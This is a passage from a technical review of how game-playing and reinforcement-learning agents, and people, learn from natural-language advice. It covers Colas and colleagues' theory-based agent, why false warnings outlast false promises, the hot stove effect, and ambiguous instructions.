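Here T is a theory, E is everything the agent has experienced in the game, and L is the message. The three factors on the right are how well the theory predicts what happened, how likely a speaker would be to write the message if the theory were true, and how plausible the theory was beforehand. Advice and experience enter the same formula, so either can outweigh the other.

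Without the middle factor, this is the theory-based reinforcement learning that Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, inferred a game's rules from play and planned by simulating them, but could not learn from words.

### Theories that run as games

Each theory is a short program in the Video Game Description Language. It specifies how objects of each colour move, what happens when they collide, what earns points, and how the player wins or loses. The agent can run any theory as a game to predict what an action would do before taking it.

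The last factor, P(T), favours theories with few rules. Any two kinds of object interact with probability 0.25, and if they do, the interaction is equally likely to be any of the paper's nine types, which include killing, pushing and transforming. Before any evidence, the chance that green blocks kill the player is therefore about 0.25 / 9, or 3%.

To calculate P(E | T), the agent breaks its experience into small events, such as a yellow square moving left. For each event, it runs 20 simulations under the theory, starting just before the event and repeating the action it took, and counts how often the event occurs. If yellow squares move at random in four directions, a step to the left should occur in about 5 of the 20 simulations. If they are missiles flying left, it should occur in all 20. After four leftward steps, the likelihood is 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, under the first theory and 1 under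 the second. The agent can learn how objects move by watching them, but it usually has to touch them to learn what they do on contact.

### What a speaker would have written

The middle factor, P(L | T), requires a model of the person who wrote the message. Colas and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024. Their program describes a theory to the language model in plain sentences, asks it for advice to a new player, and calculates the probability that it would produce exactly the message received. A message with the words "avoid yellow at all cost!" gets a higher probability if the description includes the rule that yellow kills the player.

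All these probabilities are tiny, because there are countless ways to word the same advice. Colas and colleagues point out that only the ratios between theories matter, so the language model needn't be an accurate model of human speakers. But the size of the ratios determines how much contrary experience the agent needs before it gives up a claim in the message, so a language model that exaggerates them makes the agent trust the message too much.

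The prompt also asks for every important interaction and every way to win or lose. A message that doesn't mention orange therefore counts against theories in which orange kills, because a speaker that thorough would have mentioned it. People often leave things out, so the agent can draw a false conclusion from a message even when every sentence in it is true.

### A search with twenty candidates

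A game with only five kinds of object allows more than 10²⁰ theories (the paper's appendix puts it at 10³⁰), far too many to check. The agent keeps 20 at a time and improves them with a method called a particle filter:

1. It draws 20 theories to start with, using the message and the first observations as a guide.
2. It changes one rule in each theory, such as what happens when the player touches green. If the change makes the theory more probable, the agent keeps it. If the new version is only a tenth as probable, the agent keeps it one time in ten.
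3. After five such changes, it draws a new set of 20 from the old one in proportion to their probabilities. Good theories now appear several times and poor ones drop out.

The agent does this once every 20 steps, about a second of play, and 20 times whenever it dies or meets a new kind of object. With 10 theories instead of 20, the program ran faster but sometimes failed to find a good theory soon enough for the agent to survive.

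Random changes seldom hit on the right rule, so the language model helps here too. It reads the message and answers multiple-choice questions about it, for example what happens to the player on touching yellow, with "I don't know" among the options. The agent draws each new rule from the average of two distributions:

(P₀(rule) + P_LM(rule | message)) / 2

P₀ is the ordinary proposal, based on experience, and P_LM is based on the language model's answers. P₀ always keeps half of the weight, so a false message can make the true rule less likely to be proposed but can't exclude it.

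When Colas and colleagues removed these proposals, the agent's area under the learning curve fell by 0.058 but stayed 0.030 above that of an agent without advice. Messages written by other runs of the same agent had therefore raised the area by 0.088 in total. About two thirds of that gain seems to have come from finding good theories sooner, and the rest from judging them better.

In principle, a hint about where to search should not affect what the agent ends up believing. The usual version of the second step ensures this by correcting for proposals that favour some rules over others, but the paper's acceptance formula has no such correction. If the program follows that formula, the message and any mistake in it count twice, once when the agent comes up with theories and once when it scores them.

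### From theories to moves

The agent plans with its most probable theory. Its goals are collisions that it can bring about, either by touching an object or by pushing or shooting something into it. Each goal has a practical value under that theory: 10 if the collision helps to win, 8 if it protects something essential, 6 if it creates a useful tool, 2 if it collects points or resources, and otherwise 0. The agent then adds a value for exploration:

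1 − (candidates that share the most common prediction / all candidates)

Suppose 12 of the 20 theories predict that touching green kills the player, 5 predict that nothing happens and 3 predict that the player can push it. The exploration value of touching green is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. The agent picks goals at random in proportion to their total value, so it would pick a step towards winning that all the theories agree on 25 times as often as it would pick touching green. Curiosity affects its choices most when the best theory identifies no useful goal.

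After picking a goal, the agent uses simulation to look for a ten-step plan, with +100 for a win and −100 for a loss. It also runs several short simulations of the next three steps and replans if the results are unexpectedly bad.

A message can change both values. If it correctly explains how to win, the agent has a goal worth 10 before it has scored any points. If a warning leads all 20 candidate theories to predict that touching green blocks is fatal, the exploration value of touching them drops to 0, and the planner avoids them because every simulated touch ends in death. The formula measures only whether the candidates agree, so if all 20 share a mistake, it gives the agent no reason to test it.

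### Ten games and one message for each

Colas and colleagues tested the agent and 120 people on ten games of four levels each. Each person played five games, so each game had about 20 human players in each of three conditions. In the first condition, players learned only from experience. In the second, they also received one message per game from an earlier human player, and in the third, the message came from the agent. The researchers ran the agent 20 times per condition. People could reread the message as they played. Writers earned a bonus if their reader did well, and the instructions warned readers that messages might contain mistakes.

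The paper gives the number of lives per game as 15 in the procedure and the instructions to participants, but as ten in the overview and the results. The learning curves stop at ten, so perhaps people had 15 lives and the analysis covers the first ten, but the paper doesn't say so.

Without advice, the median person solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the agent solved all ten. People and the agent differed most in two games. In *relational*, players have to combine objects to make new ones. A quarter of the people tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the agent, while 40% couldn't solve even two levels. In *avoidGeorge*, a pursuer turns green blocks purple, and the player has to turn them back and keep at least one green until time runs out. The median agent finished all four levels, while the median person finished none. The agent had the advantage of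 receiving exact colours and positions as data, whereas people had to read them off a moving screen.

Colas and colleagues also ran a deep Q-learning agent and LLaMA-3.1-70B playing on its own. The Q-learning agent solved no level within ten lives, and LLaMA never solved more than one level of any game. Even with messages, LLaMA got through the first level in only three games.

That last comparison is now out of date. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer reasoning models on twelve games written in the same description language. Most of these models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The best solved 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people and 64% for EMPA. So an agent can now learn such games quickly without explicit theories. But the models received general hints about grid games, not messages from earlier players,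 so the results don't show how well these models would combine advice with experience.

Colas and colleagues left out agents that learn from reward how to use a text. Each game came with one new message, so these agents would have behaved like the deep Q-learning agent.

### What the messages improved

With a message from a human player, the median number of attempts fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. The area under the learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in all four combinations of reader and writer:

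| Reader | Gain from human messages | Gain from the agent's messages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Agent | 0.04 | 0.088 |

A gain of 0.12 means getting roughly half a level further, averaged over the lives played. The agent gained less from human messages, partly because it already learned quickly without them.

How much advice helped depended on what a player could put into words. People who read a message did little better in *aliens*, *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*, where quick reactions decide the game. People and the agent both clearly benefited in *beesAndBirds*, *jaws* and *pushBoulders*, where the main dangers are easy to describe. The paper is less clear about *portals*, which it lists both among the games where advice helped most and among those where people gained little.

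Messages also changed what players tried. Players who were warned about a danger died 37% to 67% less often in *avoidGeorge*, *relational*, *jaws* and *aliens*. In *relational*, players who had read about making tools discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. In *plaqueAttack*, players who had read that they could revive their allies learned to do so 43% to 62% faster.

These figures are less certain than the overall gains. The researchers assigned messages to readers at random, but they did not decide which messages contained a warning. Writers who warned of the danger may also have explained the goal better, which may account for some of the drop in deaths. Longer messages and fuller descriptions of how to win were associated with better results.

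Messages that helped people also tended to help the agent. Colas and colleagues take this as a sign that people and the agent combine words and experience in similar ways. But the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.24, and any two readers would likely show some correlation if some messages are better than others.

### Messages from people and from the agent

To write a message, the agent gives the language model its most probable theory and asks for advice based on it. The resulting message briefly lists the controls, goal, dangers and useful objects. People wrote more freely. Some gave strategic tips ("take time to look for safe patterns"), some used comparisons ("orange is like terminator"), and one reported being "very confused". The agent's theories can't represent such remarks because they contain only rules.

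The agent learned better from agent-written messages than from human-written ones, by 0.052. This is expected, since the same language model with the same prompt both writes and interprets the agent's messages. People also did slightly better with the agent's messages, but that difference, 0.035, could easily be due to chance.

Colas and colleagues then checked whether the agent knew more than the people did. They had it infer a theory from recordings of human play and write a message based on it. The agent still learned much better from these messages than from the people's own, by 0.21, and the researchers conclude that the difference comes from style rather than knowledge. The test doesn't fully separate the two, because a recording shows what happened to a player rather than what the player understood, and the agent may have worked out rules that the player had missed. The people who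 failed at *relational*, for example, had many recorded collisions but could hardly have explained the game.

### Two players and a false warning

The 40 people who played without advice wrote about 200 messages between them, so the 11% that contained errors would be roughly 22 messages, or about two per game.

The advice contained several kinds of error. One writer told *relational* players to push blue blocks into orange ones, when blue has to touch yellow. A sample message for *avoidGeorge* reverses the main rule and recommends turning green squares purple, which is how a player loses. A message for *jaws* begins with "I think" and lists colours to run over, although the aim is to survive. A human reader can take "I think" as a reason for caution, but the agent's speaker model makes no allowance for an unsure speaker.

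The evidence on how such errors affect a learner comes from one person and one run of the agent in the game *avoidGeorge*. Both the person and the agent stayed away from harmless green blocks after a false warning, even though the person had read that messages might contain mistakes.

This is good evidence that a false sentence can change what a player explores, but it doesn't show that the players learned more slowly or lost more lives as a result. In *avoidGeorge* the player has to protect the green blocks and restore the purple ones, and it isn't clear that touching green brings any benefit. Avoiding the green blocks may have done no harm, in which case the warning was false but not misleading. The paper also doesn't compare learning between readers of faulty messages and readers of correct ones. Such a comparison would have had little statistical power, because there were about two faulty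 messages per game and they differed in kind.

### A sincere speaker who is wrong

The agent gives a mistaken speaker's message as much weight as a correct one's because Colas and colleagues simplify the inference. Their conference slides describe three steps that produce a message. The true rules produce the first player's experience, the player forms beliefs from that experience, and those beliefs lead to the message. To infer the rules from the message, an agent would have to reverse all three steps. Colas and colleagues reverse only the last one and assume that the first player's beliefs are the true rules.

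Written out, the full version sums over everything the speaker might believe, B:

P(L | T) = Σ P(L | B) × P(B | T)

The simplification assumes that nobody believes anything false, so it sets P(B | T), the probability that a person believes B when the truth is T, to 1 when B equals T and to 0 otherwise. A person who believes that green kills will write a warning, and the agent will take that warning as evidence that green does kill.

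A term for speaker error would put some probability on wrong beliefs. Suppose a speaker is wrong about any particular rule with probability ε, and that the only question is whether green kills or is harmless. If w₁ is the probability of the warning from a speaker who believes that green kills, and w₀ its probability from one who believes the opposite, then

P(warning | green kills) = (1 − ε)w₁ + εw₀

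P(warning | green is harmless) = εw₁ + (1 − ε)w₀

When ε is 0, the warning multiplies the odds that green kills by w₁/w₀, which can be any size. When ε is above 0, that factor cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε. For example, if a message states about six rules and 11% of messages contain an error, ε is about 0.02 and the limit is about 49.

The table shows the agent's probability that green kills. It starts from the 3% prior and assumes that each harmless touch is 100 times as likely if green is harmless as if green kills.

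| Speaker model | After the warning | After one harmless touch | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error term, w₁/w₀ = 1,000 | 97% | 22% | 0.3% |
| No error term, w₁/w₀ = 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 74% |
| ε = 0.02, w₁/w₀ = 1,000 | 57% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| ε = 0.02, w₁/w₀ = 1,000,000 | 58% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |

Without the error term, the agent's trust depends heavily on how sharply the language model distinguishes the two kinds of speaker, and adding the term removes nearly all of that dependence. It also makes the candidates disagree more. At 97%, 19 or 20 of them would predict death and the exploration value of a touch would be 0.05 or less, while at 57%, about 11 would predict death and the value would be 0.45.

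The error term weakens true warnings as well as false ones. An agent that is only 57% sure that green is deadly may touch it and die. The error term also doesn't by itself lead the agent to touch green for the first time, because the most probable theory may still be that green is deadly.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use an error rate, ε, to account for wrong answers in a version of the game Battleship. One player asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships, and a partner who sees the whole board answers. After each answer, a program multiplies the weight of every possible board that fits the answer by 1 − ε and the weight of every other board by ε. A wrong answer therefore makes the true board less probable but doesn't rule it out, and later answers can raise its probability again. Human partners answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, which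 would put ε at 0.075.

An advice-giver in an unfamiliar game is harder to model than a partner in Battleship, who can see the truth and only has to report it. A player who writes a message about green blocks may never have touched one. The chance of a mistake depends on what the player experienced, so a single error rate for all rules would be too crude. The assumed rate also has to be roughly right, since *Learning to Trust* (2025) found that agents did best when they assumed an adviser's true reliability and noticeably worse when they assumed a wrong one.

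### Messages passed down a chain

Players who know only part of a game can still build on one another's messages. Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player, keeping, editing or deleting the text they had received. The first generation won almost 20 levels across ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more on average. The chains improved about as fast per life as separate players with unlimited lives. Some players failed to win even the first level, but the next player in the chain often recovered and could even complete the game.

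Colas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their agent, using ten generations with two lives each. Later generations did better than the first in every game that the first hadn't already mastered, and in some games the second generation was close to perfect. In *plaqueAttack* and *relational*, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. *PlaqueAttack* allows two strategies, and a message that described only one could set the next agent back. In *relational*, a single wrong push can block all further progress, so a generation can fail even with good advice.

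The agent's chains are fragile because each agent describes only its most probable theory. It states a rule that 11 of its 20 candidate theories support as plainly as one that all 20 support. The next agent assumes that the writer knew the rules, so it treats the guess as knowledge. The human chains were partly protected from this because people could hedge, and could keep parts of an old message that they had not tested themselves.

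Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured such losses in chains of language models. The models explored 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one life each and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next agent. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did after four lives. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent did after about three lives or fewer.

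The 300-character limit explains only part of the loss, since a complete statement of the rules fit within it in every world. Liu kept the limit but let the writers see the full record of all earlier lives. On the ten worlds where the chains had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, the two strongest models. Some rules become apparent only by comparing several lives. A writer who has seen one life and one note can't make that comparison, and leaves out the observations a successor would need to make it. Asking the writers to revise the old note instead of writing a new one helped little.

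Liu also graded each statement in the notes. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 89% of correct statements in its next note, and the other model repeated 87%. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 60% of false statements and corrected 16%, while the other model repeated 49% and corrected 20%. Both models left out the remaining false statements. If these rates stay constant from note to note, a false statement from GPT-6.1 Sol lasts 2.5 notes on average and a correct one lasts nine.

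False statements remained rare, at 6% and 4% of the facts in late notes, but about half of the facts were missing. False claims were more common on the ten worlds with the largest losses, where they made up 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, compared with 8% on ten worlds without a loss. Even on the worlds with the largest losses, the notes were mostly true details from a single life that were of no use to a successor who started from a different position.

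## Why false warnings can outlast false promises

A true warning lets an agent learn about a danger without getting hurt. If the warning is false, the agent avoids something harmless and can discover the mistake only by doing what it was warned against.

### What true warnings buy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent collects rewards while obeying a written constraint. In the grid version, the agent looks for a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, on a map scattered with lava, water and grass. At the start of each episode it receives one sentence about what to avoid, which may limit how often it can step on lava, require it to stay two steps away from water, or forbid water only after it has walked on grass. There are 984 constraints for the grid and 2,381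 for a version with a simulated robot, most of them written by online workers.

The agent should earn as much as it can while keeping its violations within a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ h

Here cₜ is 1 if the agent breaks the constraint at step t and 0 otherwise, and h is the number of violations the sentence allows.

POLCO, the agent that Yang and colleagues designed, uses two networks. One takes the sentence as input, marks the dangerous squares in view and estimates h. It learns to do this from episodes of random movement in which the environment reports every violation. The other network then learns to choose moves using these marks. For the test, the researchers used new sentences and maps and changed the rewards, so that the agent now lost 3 points for the key. The environment no longer reported violations, so the agent had to rely on what it had learned about reading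 warnings.

Yang and colleagues report that their method earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These are best cases, and the comparisons are mostly between different ways of using the same sentences. The closest comparison to an agent with no warning is one trained only for reward, which broke the constraints far more often. In one robot test that allowed no violations, this agent also earned the most reward, so obeying a true warning can reduce reward.

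Too much caution can stop an agent from achieving anything. One training method in the study restricted the policy so heavily that its rewards hardly improved. Yang and colleagues also note that very large penalties can teach an agent to stop moving.

The warnings in HazardWorld cannot be false, because each one describes the rule the environment uses to count violations. The experiment therefore measures only the value of reliable warnings. But the network that reads the warnings can still make mistakes, and the researchers don't retrain it on the new tasks. If it marks a harmless square as dangerous, nothing that happens there corrects the mark, although the other network could still learn to ignore it.

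### Penalties for moves that were allowed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that turns the warning into a penalty without a true record of violations. The language model GPT-3.5 first shortens the warning to its essentials. A second model then converts the shortened warning and a description of the agent's situation into vectors. If their cosine similarity passes a threshold, the program counts a violation. It raises the weight of the penalty while the count is above the limit and lowers it when the count is below.

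Similarity scores handle negation poorly, but that matters less here than it did for added rewards. The program treats every sentence as a prohibition, so it should penalise the agent for touching lava whether the vector reflects "touch the lava" or "do not touch the lava".

On one grid layout, the program caught 98.0% of the real violations, but 10.2% of its alarms were false. In some tasks, the agents broke the constraints less often than agents trained on the true record. Lou and colleagues think the false alarms may be the reason. If the program penalises moves that are risky but allowed, like walking along the edge of a cliff, the agent learns to stay further from the danger.

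This caution didn't always reduce the reward. On a map with randomly scattered hazards, the penalised agents earned more than agents that ignored the warnings. Rewards on that map shrank with time, and an agent that finished quickly also had fewer chances to break the constraint. On another map, with a single safe path through lava, removing the shortening step raised violations from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode while the reward stayed about the same.

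When a warning works as a penalty, the agent can't discover that it is false by trying the move again, as with other added penalties. An agent that treats the warning as evidence could learn this from a single try, but it has little reason to make the move.

### Is green worth a try?

The person and the program that avoided harmless green blocks after a false warning were in this position. A small calculation shows when it is sensible to avoid the blocks and how much reward is lost by doing so.

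Suppose green is deadly in 20% of games. A deadly touch costs 5 points and ends the episode. In the other games, touching green is harmless and earns 2 points in every episode. An agent without an adviser expects a trial to bring

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6

so it tries green and learns the truth.

Now add a speaker who warns with probability 0.9 if green is deadly and 0.05 if it is harmless. After a warning, the probability of danger is

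(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

and a trial is worth

0.18 × 2 − 0.82 × 5 ≈ −3.7

The agent leaves green alone, which is the right choice if it has only one episode left. With more episodes ahead, a trial also has value as information, because an agent that finds green harmless can collect 2 points every time. If n episodes remain, including the one with the trial, the trial pays when

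0.182 × 2n > 0.818 × 5

which means n must be at least 12. An agent that considers only the current episode will never make the trial, however many episodes it has left. Neither will one that discounts each later episode by 0.9, because an endless series of 2-point rewards is then worth only 20 points, and 0.182 × 20 is less than the expected loss of 4.1.

The next table shows what happens in 1,000 such games if the agent always obeys a warning and otherwise tries green.

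| Green is | Speaker | Games | First episode | Mistaken belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | warns | 180 | avoids green | no |
| Deadly | is silent | 20 | touches green, loses 5 | no |
| Harmless | warns | 40 | avoids green, misses 2 | yes |
| Harmless | is silent | 760 | touches green, gains 2 | no |

The speaker makes 60 mistakes, of which 20 are missing warnings and 40 are false warnings. After one episode, the agents have corrected all the missing warnings but none of the false ones.

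A true warning saves the agent 5 points only once, since an unwarned agent would have learned to avoid green after its first touch, but a false warning loses the agent 2 points in every episode. Across the 1,000 games, the true warnings save 900 points in total and the false ones lose 80 points per episode, so the losses overtake the savings in the twelfth episode. From then on, an agent that always obeys this speaker does worse on average than one with no adviser, even though 82% of the warnings are true.

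### The short life of a false promise

Suppose instead that an equally reliable speaker says green is good. The speaker would say this with probability 0.9 if green is harmless and 0.05 if it is deadly. The probability of danger drops to about 1.4%, and the agent touches green in the first episode. If the promise is false, the agent loses 5 points and stops believing it. In this game the promise does no extra harm, because an agent without advice would have tried green anyway. In a game where the agent would otherwise have avoided green, it loses 5 points once by believing the false promise, but it loses more than that by the third episode if it believes a false warning.

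This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that false rewards do more harm than missing ones, because an added reward seems to confirm the false promise. A false promise is short-lived only if the agent receives the environment's real response and can tell it apart from the advice.

Promises can also last if they are only partly false, like the mediocre advice that the agent playing Mario was slow to abandon.

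### Random steps and irreversible harm

Forced exploration eventually exposes a false warning. Suppose an agent moves at random on 5% of its steps, chooses among four directions, and stands next to a green block on ten steps per episode. It has a 1.25% chance of touching the block by accident on each of these steps, or about 12% per episode. The false belief therefore lasts between eight and nine episodes on average. But an agent that believes the warning will probably stay away from the block. If it stands next to the block only once per episode, the average rises to 80 episodes.

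An agent like the advice-guided R-MAX, which keeps trying unknown actions until none are left, is certain to find such an error in a deterministic environment. Neither kind of agent can test only the false warnings. With the speaker from the example, agents touch 4.5 deadly blocks for every harmless one they discover, losing 22.5 points. At 2 points per episode, they need 12 episodes to recover that loss.

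When the harm is irreversible, a false promise becomes worse than a false warning. Suppose a deadly touch destroys the robot, which has 20 episodes left and would earn 10 points in each from other work. Believing a false promise then loses it 200 points on the first touch, while believing a false warning loses it 40 points over all 20 episodes. The robot learns that the promise was false, but can no longer use that knowledge. Having more episodes left doesn't make a trial worthwhile either, because the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain. A designer may therefore reasonably accept many false warnings, or look for a way to test them without risking the robot.

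### The hot stove effect

Researchers in psychology and management have described the same asymmetry in learning without advice. Someone who burns a hand on a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too, and so never learn that they are safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the general pattern the hot stove effect, in which learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. In the restaurant example from *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), people go back to places they liked, so they are more likely to correct an opinion that was too good than one that was too bad.

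*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that a learner can keep underestimating an option if it tries the option less often after poor results, even without avoiding it completely. In the paper's example, an option pays 0 on average, with some random variation. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

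If the first two results average +1, ten further results at the true average of 0 bring the estimate down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single further result leaves the estimate at −2/3, or about −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones leave a larger trace. The average error over many learners is

−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

where k is the number of first tries, h the number of further tries after a good start, l the number after a bad start, and σ the standard deviation of the payoffs. With σ at 1, the error is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero. If they gave up entirely after a bad start, the error would be −0.235. It disappears when h equals l, and it grows in proportion to σ, so options with variable results suffer most.

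These learners start from their own bad luck, but a false warning can have the same effect. If an agent counts a warning as two results of −1 and a promise as two results of +1, the same arithmetic applies. After as many further tries as in the example, the agent has unlearned five sixths of the false promise but only a third of the false warning.

More careful reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who account for the size of their sample. Their estimates are correct on average over all the options they might have met. But if they try an option more often when they think well of it, most of them still end up with an estimate below that average, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. Similarly, the warned agent's 82% is exactly the right probability given its information, yet in 40 of the 220 games with a warning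 it keeps avoiding something harmless.

According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory, because they keep trying options that look bad. However, they also stay longer with options that really are bad. An agent faces the same trade-off when it takes random steps to check its warnings.

### People who follow false instructions

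Experiments with people show that false promises can also last. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose repeatedly between options that gave rewards with different probabilities. The researchers falsely told them that a particular option was the most likely to give a reward, or the least likely. People kept following the instruction even when their experience contradicted it.

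Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. People might learn the true values but let the instruction override them when they choose, or the instruction might distort learning itself by making people give more weight to results that agree with it and less to results that contradict it. The model that best fitted people's choices supported the second explanation. Distorted learning makes an error last longer, because people who stop following the instruction still have to relearn the true values. Similarly, in reinforcement-learning agents, errors from advice that changes rewards or value estimates can outlast errors from advice that only proposes actions.

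A small model shows how distorted learning can keep a false promise alive. Let an option pay 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and let b be the factor by which the learner enlarges good surprises and shrinks bad ones. The estimate Q settles, on average, where the two kinds of correction balance:

p × b × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × Q / b

If the option gives a reward 30% of the time and b is 1, the estimate settles at the correct 0.30. It settles at 0.63 when b is 2 and at 0.79 when b is 3. The learner with b at 3 would prefer this option to one that gives a reward 70% of the time, and more tries wouldn't change that. A false warning can last even with a learner who would judge results fairly, because the learner avoids the option and so gets no results from it, whereas a false promise lasts only if the learner misjudges the results.

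*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across such research, accurate advice can significantly improve people's performance and inaccurate advice often harms it.

People recovered better in a more recent experiment. In *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025) gave about 60 people a series of games with five options and 20 choices per game. People saw a helpful hint ("this option is the best"), a misleading hint or no hint, and any hint stayed on the screen throughout. They chose the best option most often with helpful hints and least often with misleading ones. With a misleading hint, they did worse at first than people without a hint, but improved as they played.

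One reason may be that people tested even good advice. Those who received a perfect hint usually chose the best option first, then tried others for about five to seven choices. They lost some points this way, but the same habit would let them discover a false hint.

The task also made false hints easy to detect. Each option's results varied by only about 3 points around its average, while the averages were often 10 or more points apart, so people could learn a good deal from a single try. In the experiment by Doll and colleagues, a good option sometimes failed and a bad one sometimes succeeded, so no single result could refute the instruction. The misleading hint that Su and colleagues give as an example was also fairly mild. It claimed that an option worth 20 was better than one worth 60, but it gave people no reason to avoid the best option, which was worth 70.

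The same study includes a Bayesian model that gives zero probability to any set of values that contradicts a categorical hint such as "option 3 is the best". If this rule were applied strictly to a false hint, the model would rule out the true values, and no amount of experience could restore them.

### What children don't try after a lesson

Advice can discourage exploration without containing a warning. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror. For one group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off to do something else. For a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group was shown none of the functions.

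| What the adult did | Average playing time | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 seconds | 1.3 |
| Found it by accident | 133 seconds | 1.2 |
| Showed no function | 206 seconds | 1.15 |

The taught children also spent 68% of their time on the squeaking tube, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the accident.

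Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as a reasonable inference. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else. Suppose a child thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden light, and that a teacher who knew of one would show it 90% of the time. When the teacher finishes without showing a light, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

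After an interrupted lesson, the probability that there is a light stays closer to 30%, because the teacher might have been about to show it. A child who wrongly concludes that there is no light has little reason to look for the button and so, as with a false warning, is unlikely to discover the mistake. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult, who might have needed to learn something different.

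The effect was about half a function per child, and it depends on how the adult teaches. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* reports a similar experiment with a four-function toy. Instruction led preschoolers to explore the target function more deeply. They tried fewer other actions and found fewer functions only if the adult had also demonstrated the target function.

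## Ambiguous and incomplete advice

The preschool children who missed the toy's hidden light had heard only true statements, but they guessed wrongly about what the adult had left out. Natural-language advice leaves several kinds of gaps.

| Advice | What is left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the ball" | Which of two balls (an unclear referent) | The agent takes the wrong one |
| "Walk through the gate" | The lasers must be off (an unstated condition) | The agent dies at a gate that it could have passed |
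| "Open the door and take the box" | The agent must fetch the key (a missing step) | The agent pushes at a locked door |
| "Red mushrooms are good" | Plain red ones are poisonous (a rule stated too generally) | The agent eats the exception |

The last sentence is strictly false, but an agent that finds the exception does better than one that rejects the whole rule. A missing step is often harmless because the agent may find it by exploring, as agents in Montezuma's Revenge did. But a message that describes only one of two strategies can hurt a reader's performance.

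The difference between ambiguous and false advice matters most after a failure. Röder (2026), in *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, treats an instruction as the set of situations that would satisfy it. If someone says "pick up the red object" and adds "actually, the cube", the new set lies inside the old one. If they add "sorry, the blue object" instead, the two sets don't overlap. After a failure, an agent should try another reading of an ambiguous instruction but drop a false one.

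### One sentence, two tasks

Suppose a room holds a red ball and a blue ball, and the agent hears "get the ball" in every episode. The speaker wants the red ball in half of the episodes and the blue one in the rest, and the agent has no other way to know which. The right ball earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Each ball therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the agent's estimate of its value settles around that number. More training won't change the estimate because it is already correct.

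The value of 0.5 is an average over two tasks that would each be easy to solve on its own. A slot machine that pays 1 on half of its pulls has the same value. If the agent may try again after a failure, pulling the lever a second time brings its total chance of a win to 75%. With the balls, taking the same one again leaves the chance at 50%, while switching raises it to 100%. An agent that knows only the value can't tell which situation it is in.

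### Learning a distribution of values

In *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns how likely each total reward is, not only the average. The method divides the range of possible totals into fixed levels, and a network learns a probability for each. The agent can then distinguish a guaranteed reward of 0.5 from an even chance of 0 or 1.

Xie and colleagues use "ambiguity" in a narrow sense. They assume that every instruction specifies exactly one task, and that the difficulty is using few examples to tell the tasks apart. In a small experiment, they used numbers as instructions. Each number referred to one of ten places on a grid, but the agent wasn't told which. It learned from a fixed record of up to 1,024 random attempts. The agent usually reached the right place when there were fewer than 16 instructions, but success dropped sharply with 512, which left only about two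 attempts per instruction. Doubling the size of the network didn't solve the problem.

Their theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to tell M tasks apart with probability 1 − η:

n_value ≥ C_value × log(3M²/η) / δ²

n_dist ≥ C_dist × log(3M²/η) / d²

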